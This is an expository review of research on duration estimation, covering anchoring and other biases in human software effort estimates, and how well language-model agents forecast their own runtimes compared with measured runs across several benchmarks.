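Reminding people of their past errors, instead of calculating the range, did not raise their maximum estimates in an experiment by Jørgensen and Moløkken. Nineteen teams at a Norwegian software company estimated the same web project and gave a minimum and maximum that they were "almost sure" of. Nine of the teams first wrote down how often similar projects at the company had overrun, and by how much. On average, they recalled that about a third had overrun by more than 50%. Their maximums should therefore have been well above 150% of their estimates, but averaged only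 146%, about the same as the 150% of the teams without the reminder.

Those nine teams did use their memories to raise the minimum, which averaged 88% of the estimate, compared with 71% for the other teams. Their ranges were therefore narrower. One team set its minimum at 110% of its best estimate because it had never seen a similar project take less. That should have led the team to raise its estimate.

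### Feedback and combined estimates

Feedback after each task can improve ranges without any calculation. In an experiment that Jørgensen and Moløkken describe, 12 software professionals gave 90% ranges for the effort of 30 completed maintenance tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Their ranges contained the actual effort for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten. The ranges were still too narrow after 20 tasks with immediate feedback. All 12 received feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier tasks towards the end.

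Experience with a task doesn't correct every kind of error in people's time estimates. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, had people estimate how long a laboratory task would take after seeing a suggested duration. The suggestion distorted their estimates even after they had repeatedly estimated and done the task.

A team can also average its members' estimates, which removes errors that differ between people but not optimism that they share. Suppose a job takes 40 hours and four people estimate 20, 30, 50 and 60. Each is wrong by 10 or 20 hours, but their average is exactly right. If they instead estimate 16, 24, 32 and 40, the average is 28, which is 12 hours too low. The four individual errors also average 12 hours, so combining the estimates gains nothing.

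Planning poker, which many software teams use, adds a discussion. Each member privately picks a card with an estimate, and then everyone shows their cards at once. The members with the highest and lowest estimates explain why they chose them, and the team repeats the process until it agrees. Picking cards privately keeps the first number spoken from influencing the other estimates. The discussion can reduce shared optimism if somebody mentions a step that the rest forgot, but not if everybody forgot it.

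Agreement within a team is weak evidence that its estimate is right. The 19 Norwegian teams did not use planning poker, but each agreed on an estimate after working together for an hour or more from the same 12-page specification. Their estimates ranged from 88 to 5,200 hours. Much of this difference probably arose because the teams understood the specification very differently, and discussion within one team would not have shown its members how another team understood it.

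### Expectations, deadlines and irrelevant details

People's estimates tend to shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Jørgensen (2008), in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation*, describes an experiment with software professionals at a seminar. Without an anchor, they estimated an average of 456 hours for a system. Those who read that the customer thought 1,000 hours reasonable estimated 555, and those who read that the customer thought 50 hours reasonable estimated 99. Both groups had also read that the customer knew very little about the work and that they should ignore the customer's expectation. Most of the professionals said the expectation hadn't influenced them at all.

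Details that don't affect the work can also change estimates. Students estimated 117 hours on average from a one-page specification, and 173 when larger type and wider margins stretched the same text to seven pages. In another experiment, professionals estimated 20 hours for a programming task, and 39 when the specification also included irrelevant facts, such as which desktop applications the users had. Both changes raised the estimates, so in a company that usually estimates too low, they could by luck make an estimate more accurate.

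These experiments gave people little time and often did not let them work as they normally would. Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) ran a more realistic test in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*. They paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. The companies did not know they were in an experiment, and most expected to spend between 40 and 200 hours on the estimates. Each company received either the original specification of a project or an altered one, chosen at random. The table compares the size of the effects in the two settings, using averages for the laboratory and medians for the companies.

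| What changed | Laboratory estimates, in hours | Companies' estimates, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same text on fewer pages | 117 instead of 173 (−32%) | 295 instead of 330 (−11%) |
| Customer mentions a very low figure | 99 instead of 456 (−78%) | 724 instead of 956 (−24%) |
| Customer wants the work done in three weeks | | 142 instead of 214 (−34%) |

The low figure was about a tenth of the usual estimate in both settings, but it influenced the companies much less. A fourth change, which told the companies how little effort had gone into the old system, also affected estimates less than in the laboratory. Jørgensen and Grimstad found a large and statistically significant decrease only for the short schedule, and it was almost as strong as in laboratory experiments. A short schedule should, if anything, increase the work, because more people have to coordinate. Some companies may have taken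 the short schedule as a hint that the customer wanted something simple, but it could also have encouraged wishful thinking.

Companies' own earlier bids may also influence their later ones. For *The Effects of the Format of Software Project Bidding Processes*, Jørgensen had 30 companies bid for both a full and a reduced version of the same project. Some saw the full specification first and others the reduced one, and the order made an important difference to their bids. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that professionals gave much lower estimates when asked how much they could complete in a given number of hours than when asked how many hours the work would take. They believe this is also a kind of anchoring.

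Knowing about anchoring helps only partly. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen asked developers how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project, after first asking some whether it was more than 1 and others whether it was less than 200. Among developers with no training on bias, the median answer was 10 after the low number and 100 after the high one. Among those who had just attended a workshop of two to three hours on such biases, the medians were 10 and 30. The developers weren't randomly assigned to the workshop, so some of the difference may come from the companies they worked for.

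Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort* that the most reliable protection against misleading information is never to see it. Someone who will not make the estimate can first remove budgets, wishes and irrelevant details from the specification. Jørgensen advises estimators to read the removed material only after estimating, and to change their estimate only for a very good reason. If the estimate exceeds the budget, the customer should cut features instead of asking for a lower number.

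### Listing more risks

Teams often list what could go wrong before they estimate, but Jørgensen, in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, found signs that putting more effort into this can make estimates more optimistic rather than more cautious. In three experiments with about 50 developers each, he randomly chose half to spend more effort on listing risks. Their median estimates were 150, 80 and 200 hours, compared with 160, 120 and 316 hours for the others. Four companies had taken about 700 hours to build almost the same system as the one in the third experiment, so the lower estimate there was clearly worse.

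None of these three differences is statistically significant. Combining the three one-sided tests with equal weight gives a p-value of about 0.06. In a fourth experiment, 29 project managers judged whether a conference would succeed. Those who listed more risks gave it a median chance of 70%, compared with 55% for those who listed fewer, but this difference was not statistically significant either. An earlier experiment by Sanna and Schwarz supports the idea. Students who had to think of 12 ways to fail an exam were more optimistic about their result, and about when they would finish preparing, than students who had to think of three.

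People usually name the worst risks first. In the experiment where developers rated their risks, 15 of 25 rated the first one they listed as highly severe, but only 3 of 23 gave the last one that rating. Someone who has just struggled to think of another minor problem may conclude that the project is fairly safe. Listing risks may also make people feel in control of them, since the developers who listed more also tended to rate their own competence higher. Jørgensen suspects that the effect weakens if some time passes between listing the risks and making the estimate. He still recommends looking for risks, because finding a serious one that nobody had noticed should raise the estimate.

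### The records a good estimate needs

Methods that use past tasks need cases similar enough to the new one. When the aim is to estimate a range, the past estimates should have been about as uncertain as the new one, even if the work itself was different. A programmer adding a familiar feature to an unfamiliar application may learn more from other work on unfamiliar applications than from earlier versions of the feature. Jørgensen and Sjøberg judged similarity by project size and estimation method, and suggest that experienced managers could also choose the cases.

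Estimators also need records of how long tasks took, because their memories can be wrong. To calculate their errors, they need the original estimates too. Jørgensen and colleagues searched for usable records and found that few projects keep both. The recorded estimates should all be of the same kind, not a mixture of bids and honest forecasts.

Finally, people need to see their errors soon after each task, as numbers they can apply to the next estimate. A programmer can do all this by writing down an estimate before each task and the actual hours after it. But the worst 5% of tasks is only one in 20, so a 90% range based on fewer than 20 comparable tasks is largely a guess.

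## What a language model can know about its own speed

To forecast its own runtime, an agent has to estimate several quantities, and it has no direct view of some of them. If the agent does one thing at a time, a task's wall-clock time is

T = N / v + P + U + W,

where N is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, and v is the number it writes per second. P is the time it spends processing input, U is the time its tools take to run, and W is the time it waits for a server or a network.

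Suppose the date filter takes 40,000 output tokens. Writing them takes 8.3 minutes at 80 tokens a second, about the speed Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 16.7 minutes at 40 tokens a second. With the other times in the table below, the whole task takes 15 minutes at the higher speed and 23.4 minutes at the lower one, although the agent does the same work.

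| Term | In the example | What the agent can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, N | 40,000 | A guess, based on the task and the code |
| Generation speed, v | 80 per second | Nothing, unless someone states it or the agent measures it |
| Input processing, P | 1.7 minutes | Little, since it depends on the server and on how long the session gets |
| Tool time, U | 4 minutes | Often a fair idea, for example from a log of earlier test runs |
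| Waiting, W | 1 minute | Almost nothing, since it depends on other users' traffic |

### The missing-information argument

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi argues that language models cannot estimate their own runtimes because they lack the necessary information. A model learns from its training text how long tasks take people, and it knows the current time if the prompt states it. It has no access to its own generation speed or to the time that passes while it writes. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's service with network delay, and 20 seconds on a home graphics card, so the model can't work out its speed from what it has written.

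A model could learn a typical speed in training, but some providers now offer the same model at more than one speed. Even a model that correctly identifies exactly which model it is may therefore be wrong about how fast it is running.

Not knowing its own speed can explain why a model's forecasts are all wrong by the same factor, but not why it puts tasks in the wrong order. Suppose a model knew its token count exactly but assumed that it wrote 20 tokens a second instead of 80. Its forecasts of writing time would all be four times too long, and a user could correct them by dividing by four. Garikaparthi found that models also got the order wrong. On pairs of tasks he had selected to be hard, they identified the longer task about as often as they would have by guessing. Both tasks in a pair ran on the same model in the same setup, so the models had probably misjudged how much they would write.

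Agents also have more information than a model that answers a single question, because most of them can run a command that prints the time. An agent could time itself on a small piece of work and calculate its speed.

### What models know about human durations

A model without information about its own speed may base its time estimates on its training text. People wrote most of that text, and when they mention how long work takes, they usually mean work done by people. For example, a programmer complains on a forum that a bug took all afternoon to fix, or a project plan allows two weeks for moving a database. Records of how long a particular AI agent took are presumably much rarer, and they go out of date whenever models or servers change.

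Models estimate these human durations only moderately well. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 real software tasks. The developers had estimated how long each task would take and then tracked the time they spent.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on logarithmic scales |
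|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, given ten example tasks with their times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude was nearly as good as the developers at ranking the tasks, but clearly worse at judging how much longer one task would take than another. It overestimated short tasks, underestimated long ones, and tended to overestimate overall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude because the developers knew the code, had seen how long similar tasks took, and may have adjusted their work to fit their estimates.

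Claude's estimates were much more consistent than accurate. When Anthropic reworded the question about the human worker, answers to the different versions correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on logarithmic scales. Rewording the question for the same model is therefore a poor way to check whether its estimate is right.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate how long tasks would take human experts, with reference points in the prompt. One set of tasks was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software issues that annotators had sorted into four groups, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The models' estimates were so close together that they barely distinguished the longer groups. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles from competitions, the models got the order broadly right but consistently overestimated the times. Cybench records the time of the first solver, who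 was probably faster than a typical expert, so part of the overestimate may not be a mistake.

BRIDGE estimates how long a task takes a human without asking a model. It infers the task's difficulty from which AI models solve it, then converts that difficulty into human time using tasks that METR had timed. On the Cybench puzzles that at least one model had solved, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The record of which models succeed therefore contains information about human durations that the two models' own estimates lacked.

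In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for work that METR's staff had done with Claude Code. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with 34 estimates by the staff on logarithmic scales. They were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's estimates, and mostly higher. This was easier than forecasting, because GPT-5 could look at the finished code. Nobody had timed the work without AI, so GPT-5's estimates could only be compared with the staff's guesses.

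### Whose time an agent estimates

Models tend to overestimate how long tasks take people, and agents mostly overestimate how long their own tasks take. One possible explanation is that an agent asked about its own runtime gives its estimate for a person. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in a preliminary study with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". The models saw only text and answered in a single turn.

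On average, Fable's estimate for the professional was about four times its estimate for itself, and Sol's was about three times. Rewording that kept the meaning had much smaller effects. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by about 10%, and replacing the professional with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. The models clearly distinguish their own time from a person's, so they don't simply repeat human figures.

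On short tasks, neither model expected to be faster than the professional, but on long ones both expected to be about ten times faster. The main exception was OSWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating a computer through its windows and menus, where both models expected the person to be faster. The gap was largest for rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua. Fable estimated 240,000 minutes for a professional, which is about two years of full-time work, and 480 minutes for itself. Sol estimated 250,000 minutes for a professional and 240 for itself.

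This experiment doesn't show how the models arrived at the estimates for themselves. They may have seen records of agents' runs in training, or they may shorten a human estimate because they have read that AI is fast. The estimates for LuaJIT are a full working day and half a working day, which look more like human units than the result of a calculation with tokens. When the models explained the estimates for themselves, they again took the inside view, listing the technical steps without mentioning that they were AI agents or giving any sign that they had considered their speed.

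The discount was also too small for Sol, whose forecasts in the main experiment were still about three times too long. On short tasks the models applied no discount, so they may well have given the human figure as their own.

### Signals inside the model

An agent that knew its speed would still need to know how much it was going to write. Companies that run language models also want to predict response length, because they can cut the average wait by handling requests with short responses first. *OUTLETS* (2026) divides the prediction methods into three groups: training the model to state the length before it answers, training a smaller model to predict it, and estimating it from the model's internal states.

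Internal states are the lists of numbers that a model computes from the text so far and uses to choose the next token. To test whether a quantity can be predicted from them, researchers train a probe, a small predictor that takes only these numbers as input. *Don't Stop Me Now* (Shahout, Malach and colleagues, 2024) describes TRAIL, a system that probes Llama-3-8B, a small open model, after every token to predict how many tokens are left. It worked best on the model's middle layers, where its average error was 2.66 times smaller than that of a separate language model given only the prompt. TRAIL had the advantage of using the response as it was generated. The responses were also short, and predictions only went up to 512 tokens.

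Probes can also predict length before the model has written anything. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) argues that this should be possible because a model that can decide when to stop must encode signals of the eventual length. But a model could decide when to stop without encoding the length at the start, just as someone reading a book aloud knows when to stop without knowing beforehand how many pages there are. Only experiments can show whether the signal is there that early.

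Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, ran such experiments on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes read the internal state at the last token of the prompt. On ordinary questions, such as school mathematics and trivia, the probes' average error was between 57% and 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. The probes therefore found a real signal, though on some sets of questions they did only slightly better than the constant guess.

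Even a perfect probe would have made errors, because a model's answers to the same question may vary in length. To measure this unavoidable error, Merzouk and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of a set of school mathematics problems ten times. The answers differed from the typical length for the same problem by about 35 tokens on average. Always guessing the median length for the whole set gave an average error of 59 tokens. The probe's average error was 42 tokens, which is about 69% of the possible improvement over that guess. A simple formula that used only the prompt's length and words achieved about half as much improvement as the probe, so some of the signal is just that certain kinds of question get longer answers.

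The estimate inside the model also changes as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B, another small model, the probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often comes before a correction. The prediction fell by about one token at comparable points elsewhere. The rise may reflect information inside the model that more work was coming, but the probe could also just have learned that "Wait" tends to come before more text.

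Similar signals exist in models that reason at length before answering. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found, mainly in Qwen models, that a probe could predict the number of reasoning tokens from the question alone. Changing the strength of certain directions in the internal states changed how much the model reasoned, so the signal seems to help control the length. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that internal states also indicate how far a model has got through its reasoning, but less clearly when the reasoning is long. That is a problem for forecasting agents' work, which can involve far more text than these experiments did.

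A model can contain a useful estimate of its response length and still give a bad answer when asked for it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared probes of models' internal states with the models' own predictions of response length. In models trained to follow instructions, the probes' estimates correlated strongly with the true lengths. When asked directly, most of those models did only slightly better than models without that training, whose answers had almost no correlation with the true lengths. The study used small models from 2023 and 2024, so larger and newer ones may report more of what their internal states contain.

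Predicting the length of a single response also isn't enough to forecast an agent's whole task. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokenCast* that an agent's later requests depend on the results of its earlier actions. If the date filter breaks an old test, the agent will write another few thousand tokens, and its internal state at the start can't show whether this will happen. They adapted TRAIL and the entropy-guided method to predict the total tokens of a coding task before it began. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the average errors were 232,000 tokens for TRAIL and 209,000 for the entropy-guided method. The agent's own forecast, made after inspecting the files, was off by 221,000 on average, so reading internal states had no clear advantage over asking the agent.

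### From tokens to seconds

Models seem to understand that longer texts take longer to write. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) propose that a model infers the passage of time from the amount of text, which they call the token-time hypothesis. They showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths, told them that the same system had written both responses at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67% to 92% of the time, and 93% to 100% of the time when the prompt gave the token counts.

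This result is weaker evidence of a sense of time than it may seem. The models were judging finished text, and at a constant speed the longer response always takes longer, so they only had to compare two lengths. They didn't have to estimate seconds or predict how much they would write.

In other versions, Wang and colleagues added false timestamps that made the longer response appear to have taken less time, and counted an answer as correct if it followed the timestamps. When the prompt also gave token counts, the two smallest models were correct only 13% and 16% of the time, because they usually still chose the longer text. The two models trained to reason at length were correct 94% and 99% of the time. Stronger models can therefore use timestamps, when they have them, instead of assuming that more text means more time. This matters for agents because running tools and waiting add minutes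 without adding text.

### Which limits would remain

A provider could close the main gap in Garikaparthi's argument by telling an agent its current speed. An agent that correctly expected to write 40,000 tokens could then calculate that it would need 8.3 minutes. If it wrongly expected 100,000, it would forecast almost 21 minutes, so an accurate forecast would still require a good token estimate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave it to future work to test whether agents forecast better when they know their speed.

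Other records would fill other gaps in the agent's knowledge. A log of earlier test runs shows how long the tests take, and the agent's past sessions show how much it usually writes for a small feature. A language model lacks this information only because nobody has put it in the prompt or left it where the agent can find it.

No record can remove the uncertainty about events that haven't happened yet. The agent can't know whether its first attempt will work or how busy the server will be in ten minutes, and the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. A person or a statistical model forecasting the run would face the same uncertainty. Even the best possible forecast would therefore have some error, but this uncertainty need not make forecasts too long on average.

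An agent also has some control over its runtime because it usually decides when the work is finished. After the date filter passes its tests, the agent can stop, reread the code, or write more tests. Wang and colleagues found that models shorten their answers when a user says they are in a hurry. An agent with a clock can therefore make its forecast come true by doing more or less work, even if it knows nothing about its speed.

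This doesn't help when a user wants to know the natural runtime, or when one session makes the forecast and another does the work. The forecasting session has to predict when the working session will stop. In an early study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes however complex the program was. A forecaster who had seen a few of those runs could have answered "30 minutes" every time and been close, without any information about the model's speed or the program.

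## Duration forecasts compared with measured runs

When researchers compared leading models' forecasts with measured runs in 2026, the forecasts were usually too long. On average, they were too high by a factor of 1.2 to 9. Much of that range arose because agents that gave similar forecasts often worked for very different lengths of time.

### Tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed them on the tasks. These included summaries, logic puzzles, haikus and programs of very different difficulty. Each task needed a single response, which usually took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5 and GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. Garikaparthi ran the other two, the small open models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, on data-centre chips.

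| Model | Median ratio of forecast to actual time | Mean ratio | Correlation | Correlation on logarithmic scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 7.03 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 4.41 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | 1.48 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 2.66 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The 4-to-7-times overestimate reported in the paper's summary applies only to the two OpenAI models. More than half of the open models' forecasts were too low, but a few very high ones pulled their mean ratios of forecast to actual time above 1. Their forecasts had no clear relation to the actual times. OLMo's forecasts were 1.79 times the actual time on tasks that Garikaparthi had labelled easy and 0.39 times on those labelled very hard. A model that forecasts about the same time for every task would produce this pattern.

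GPT-5's forecasts were the furthest from the true times but correlated most strongly with them. Garikaparthi also tested whether models could tell long tasks from short ones by asking which of two tasks would take longer. On random pairs the models were almost always right, because one task often took two to four times as long as the other. He then chose 26 pairs on which simple rules of thumb were meant to fail. In five pairs the durations differed by less than 5%, and in ten the tasks were of different types but took similar times. In the remaining 11, the task labeled more complex took less time. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which was labeled simpler, took 20.3 seconds.

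The four models chose correctly on 46% to 58% of the 26 pairs. On the 11 counter-intuitive pairs, GPT-5 was right only twice, and the others five or six times. Someone guessing at random would get two or fewer right 3.3% of the time, so Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 judged by apparent complexity. That may be so, but the evidence is thin. If all four models had guessed at random, independently of each other, at least one would have done this badly about 12% of the time. The recorded times also differed by less than a second in four of the 11 pairs, and in one of these the supposedly faster task took slightly longer.

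The results also depend on which pairs are chosen. A forecaster who relies on complexity will fail on pairs where complexity is misleading, even if it is a good guide to most tasks. Someone with limited time who is deciding which of two jobs to give an agent will more often face a pair like the random ones.

### Six small agentic tasks

Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tasks that required several steps, with a command line, Python and a text editor as tools.

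| Task | GPT-5, seconds taken | GPT-5, forecast divided by actual | GPT-4o, seconds taken | GPT-4o, forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 53 | 6.8 | 8 | 11 |
| Debug a project | 44 | 9.5 | 12 | 15 |
| Analyse data | 41 | 5.9 | 616 | 0.4 |
| Build a command-line tool | 75 | 8.0 | 615 | 0.8 |
| Tidy up old code | 67 | 7.1 | 609 | 0.5 |
| Write a test suite | 57 | 26 | 611 | 2.0 |

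GPT-5 succeeded at all six tasks. Its ratios imply that it forecast 4 to 25 minutes for work that took about a minute, and its bias factor is about 9. Leaving out the test suite task lowers the bias factor to about 7, which shows how much one task affects the result in such a small sample.

GPT-4o failed at four tasks, and a time limit probably ended those runs, since all four lasted just over ten minutes. If so, we can't tell from their durations how long GPT-4o would have worked without the limit. It had underestimated three of the four. Its bias factor is 1.9 and its typical miss factor is 3.6. Garikaparthi describes the agentic forecasts as 5 to 10 times off, which fits five of GPT-5's six forecasts but none of GPT-4o's.

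### A flat guess can look accurate

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave agents longer tasks. Their first study used ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and must rewrite the program from scratch. The agent had to print an estimate in minutes before doing the task in the same session. They tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex.

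| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast, in minutes | 99 | 72 |
| Mean runtime, in minutes | 85 | 17.5 |
| Range of runtimes, in minutes | 10–177 | 5–38 |
| Mean forecast divided by mean runtime | 1.16 | 4.12 |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 of the runtime | 64% | 1% |
| Slope | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Both models guessed roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus happened to work for about that long, so its forecasts were good on average, while GPT-5.5's were poor. Going by the slopes, when one program took ten times as long as another, Opus's forecast was typically only 1.7 times as long, and GPT-5.5's 1.5 times. On the programs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated about as much as GPT-5.5 did.

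Opus scored better because its runtimes happened to be close to its forecasts. If the two agents had exchanged forecasts, Opus's ratio of forecast to runtime would still have been close to 1, at 0.85 with GPT-5.5's mean forecast of 72 minutes. GPT-5.5's ratio would have been 5.7 with Opus's forecast of 99 minutes. If a user had given Opus much smaller programs, its forecasts would have been several times too long.

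Generation speed explains little of the difference in runtime. According to *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an early report on the same project, the two models wrote at similar speeds (62 and 81 tokens a second), and thinking and writing took up more than 80% of the time. Opus must therefore have worked longer mainly because it wrote more.

A forecast made in the same session as the task can influence the work that follows. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average but stopped after about a quarter of that time, so it clearly didn't stretch its work to match. Opus's forecasts were close to its runtimes, so some influence is harder to rule out.

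Garikaparthi found a similar coincidence when he varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. The median forecast was 7.8 times the actual time at the minimal setting and 3.8 times at the high setting. He argues that the ratio fell because the extra reasoning slowed GPT-5's responses, which brought the actual times closer to forecasts that had been far too long, rather than because GPT-5 had become a better forecaster.

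Qwen3-8B's forecasts were mostly too low, and switching on reasoning made the underestimate worse. The model wrote three to five times as many tokens, and its median ratio of forecast to actual duration fell from 0.78 to 0.59. The forecasts seem to have accounted for some of the added reasoning, although Garikaparthi concludes that they did not. If the model's responses took three to five times as long and its forecasts had stayed the same, the ratio would have fallen to between 0.16 and 0.26.

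### Forecasts for 222 tasks

For the main AgentTime experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The easiest to finish are multiple-choice science questions, and the longest include reproducing research papers and training a small language model to do better on a test. Many others involve editing slides, using desktop applications or fixing software. The researchers removed the benchmarks' time limits, so the agents decided when to stop. Each agent forecast a task's duration in one session and did the task in another, both times in its usual harness and at maximum reasoning effort. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 worked in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol worked in Codex.

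| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Median forecast, in minutes | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Median natural runtime, in minutes | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| Bias factor | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Typical miss factor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Slope (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.78–0.99) | 1.12 (0.97–1.29) | 0.89 (0.78–1.01) |

All three agents overestimated how long their runs would take, but Fable and Astra did so only mildly. Only about a third of their forecasts were too low, so adding a safety margin to every forecast would make most of the errors worse. Their main problem is that their forecasts miss widely in both directions. When Fable forecasts 15 minutes, a typical miss means the run takes either about 6 minutes or about 39.

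Sol's problem is mostly bias, which is easier to correct. If its errors are normally distributed on a log scale, dividing every forecast by three would lower its typical miss factor from 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable's. The assumption seems reasonable because it implies that about 82% of Sol's forecasts were too high, close to the actual 83%.

The three median forecasts are the same, but the median runtimes differ by a factor of two. Sol looks like the worst forecaster largely because it finishes sooner, as GPT-5.5 did on ProgramBench. Changing the harness has a similar effect. In the early report, Fable 5's ProgramBench estimates in Claude Code and Codex agreed to within about 20%. But Fable 5.1's runs took longer, by a median factor of 1.7, when it moved to Codex. If Fable 5.1's forecasts are as stable as Fable 5's, fewer of them will be too high in Codex, even though the agent has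 no more information about its speed there.

### Why the slopes rose

The slopes rose from about 0.2 on ProgramBench, where forecasts barely changed with task length, to about 1 in the main study, where they grew almost in proportion to it. The newer study also used different tasks and models and ran forecasting in separate sessions, and any of these changes could have raised the slopes.

The wider range of tasks is a strong candidate. Luck lowers even the best possible forecaster's slope, most of all when the tasks are similar. Suppose luck gives runtimes a variance of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. If the knowable differences between tasks have a variance of 0.1, as they might when every task is a program to rebuild, the best possible slope is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. If they have a variance of 2.7, as they might when a set contains both quiz questions and research projects, it is 0.9.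 (This does not excuse GPT-5.5's fourfold overestimate, because the best possible forecaster has no bias.)

An agent can also reach a slope near 1 without telling similar tasks apart. For example, suppose an agent forecasts 1 minute for every exam question, 10 minutes for every set of slides and 60 minutes for every program. It does two tasks of each kind, one taking half the forecast time and the other twice the forecast time. The slope within each kind is 0 because the forecast never changes, but the slope across all six tasks is 0.85. AgentTime calculates its slopes from all 222 tasks together, so the agents may still be giving nearly the same forecast for every program, as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did. Separate slopes for each benchmark would show whether the agents can distinguish between similar tasks.

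Someone who gives an agent a mix of questions and projects can already use its forecasts to decide which ones are worth waiting for, but the forecasts may help very little if the tasks are all small features for the same web application.

Newer models and separate sessions could also have helped. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko made both changes in a second ProgramBench study, using Opus 5 and Sol. They describe a linear relation between Opus 5's forecasts and its runtimes on a sample of the programs, but don't report a slope. Sol usually stopped after about 30 minutes, so its runtimes varied too little to judge its forecasts well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that they cannot isolate the effect of asking in a separate session, because the models, the sessions and the wording of the question all changed together.

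### Unfinished work and chance

Each agent is asked how long it needs to complete the task, but the timer stops when the agent ends its session, whether or not the task is complete. An agent that gives up early will therefore seem to have overestimated. In the second ProgramBench study, Sol's programs scored 82.0%, compared with 96.8% for Opus 5, whose median run was 93 minutes. If Sol had kept working until its programs scored as well as Opus 5's, some of its forecasts would have looked more accurate.

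*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an early report, found that among runs scoring at least 95%, Fable 5's forecasts were 3.1 times too high on 124 tasks and Sol's were 9.9 times too high on 136. Both figures are at least as large as those for all runs, so unfinished work doesn't seem to be the main reason for the overestimates. This comparison is imperfect because the tasks that agents complete are probably shorter than the ones they fail.

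Chance must account for some of the misses in the main experiment. Each agent did each task once without a requested duration, and a second attempt might have taken much longer or shorter. (Repeating the runs would have been expensive, as one round cost about $10,000 at list prices.)

Some of Fable's other runs suggest how large this effect is. In a separate experiment, each agent did the same tasks three times, with a different requested duration each time. The requests had little effect on Fable's run times, so its three runs of a task are a rough substitute for repeated attempts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list all three times for 15 tasks that involve office work, coding or computer use. On 14 of them, Fable's longest run took at most about twice as long as its shortest, even though the longest request was usually more than ten times the shortest. A forecaster who knew Fable's usual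 run times could therefore have missed by much less than a factor of 2.6 on most of these tasks. Run times on exam questions sometimes varied much more.

### An earlier figure for Sol

Overestimates were larger in the early report than in the main experiment, with forecasts about 3 times the measured duration for Fable 5 and 7 times for Sol. The main experiment used Fable 5.1 instead of Fable 5, but Sol was the same model in both, and its bias factor in the main experiment was only about 3.

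The early task list had 235 tasks, including 60 from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The main experiment used 28 of these. Forecasts were furthest off on short tasks such as exam questions, so including fewer of them should reduce the bias. But the share of exam questions of all kinds fell only from 33% to 23%, which could not by itself lower the bias from 7 to 3 unless Sol's overestimation factor was thousands of times larger for questions than for other tasks.

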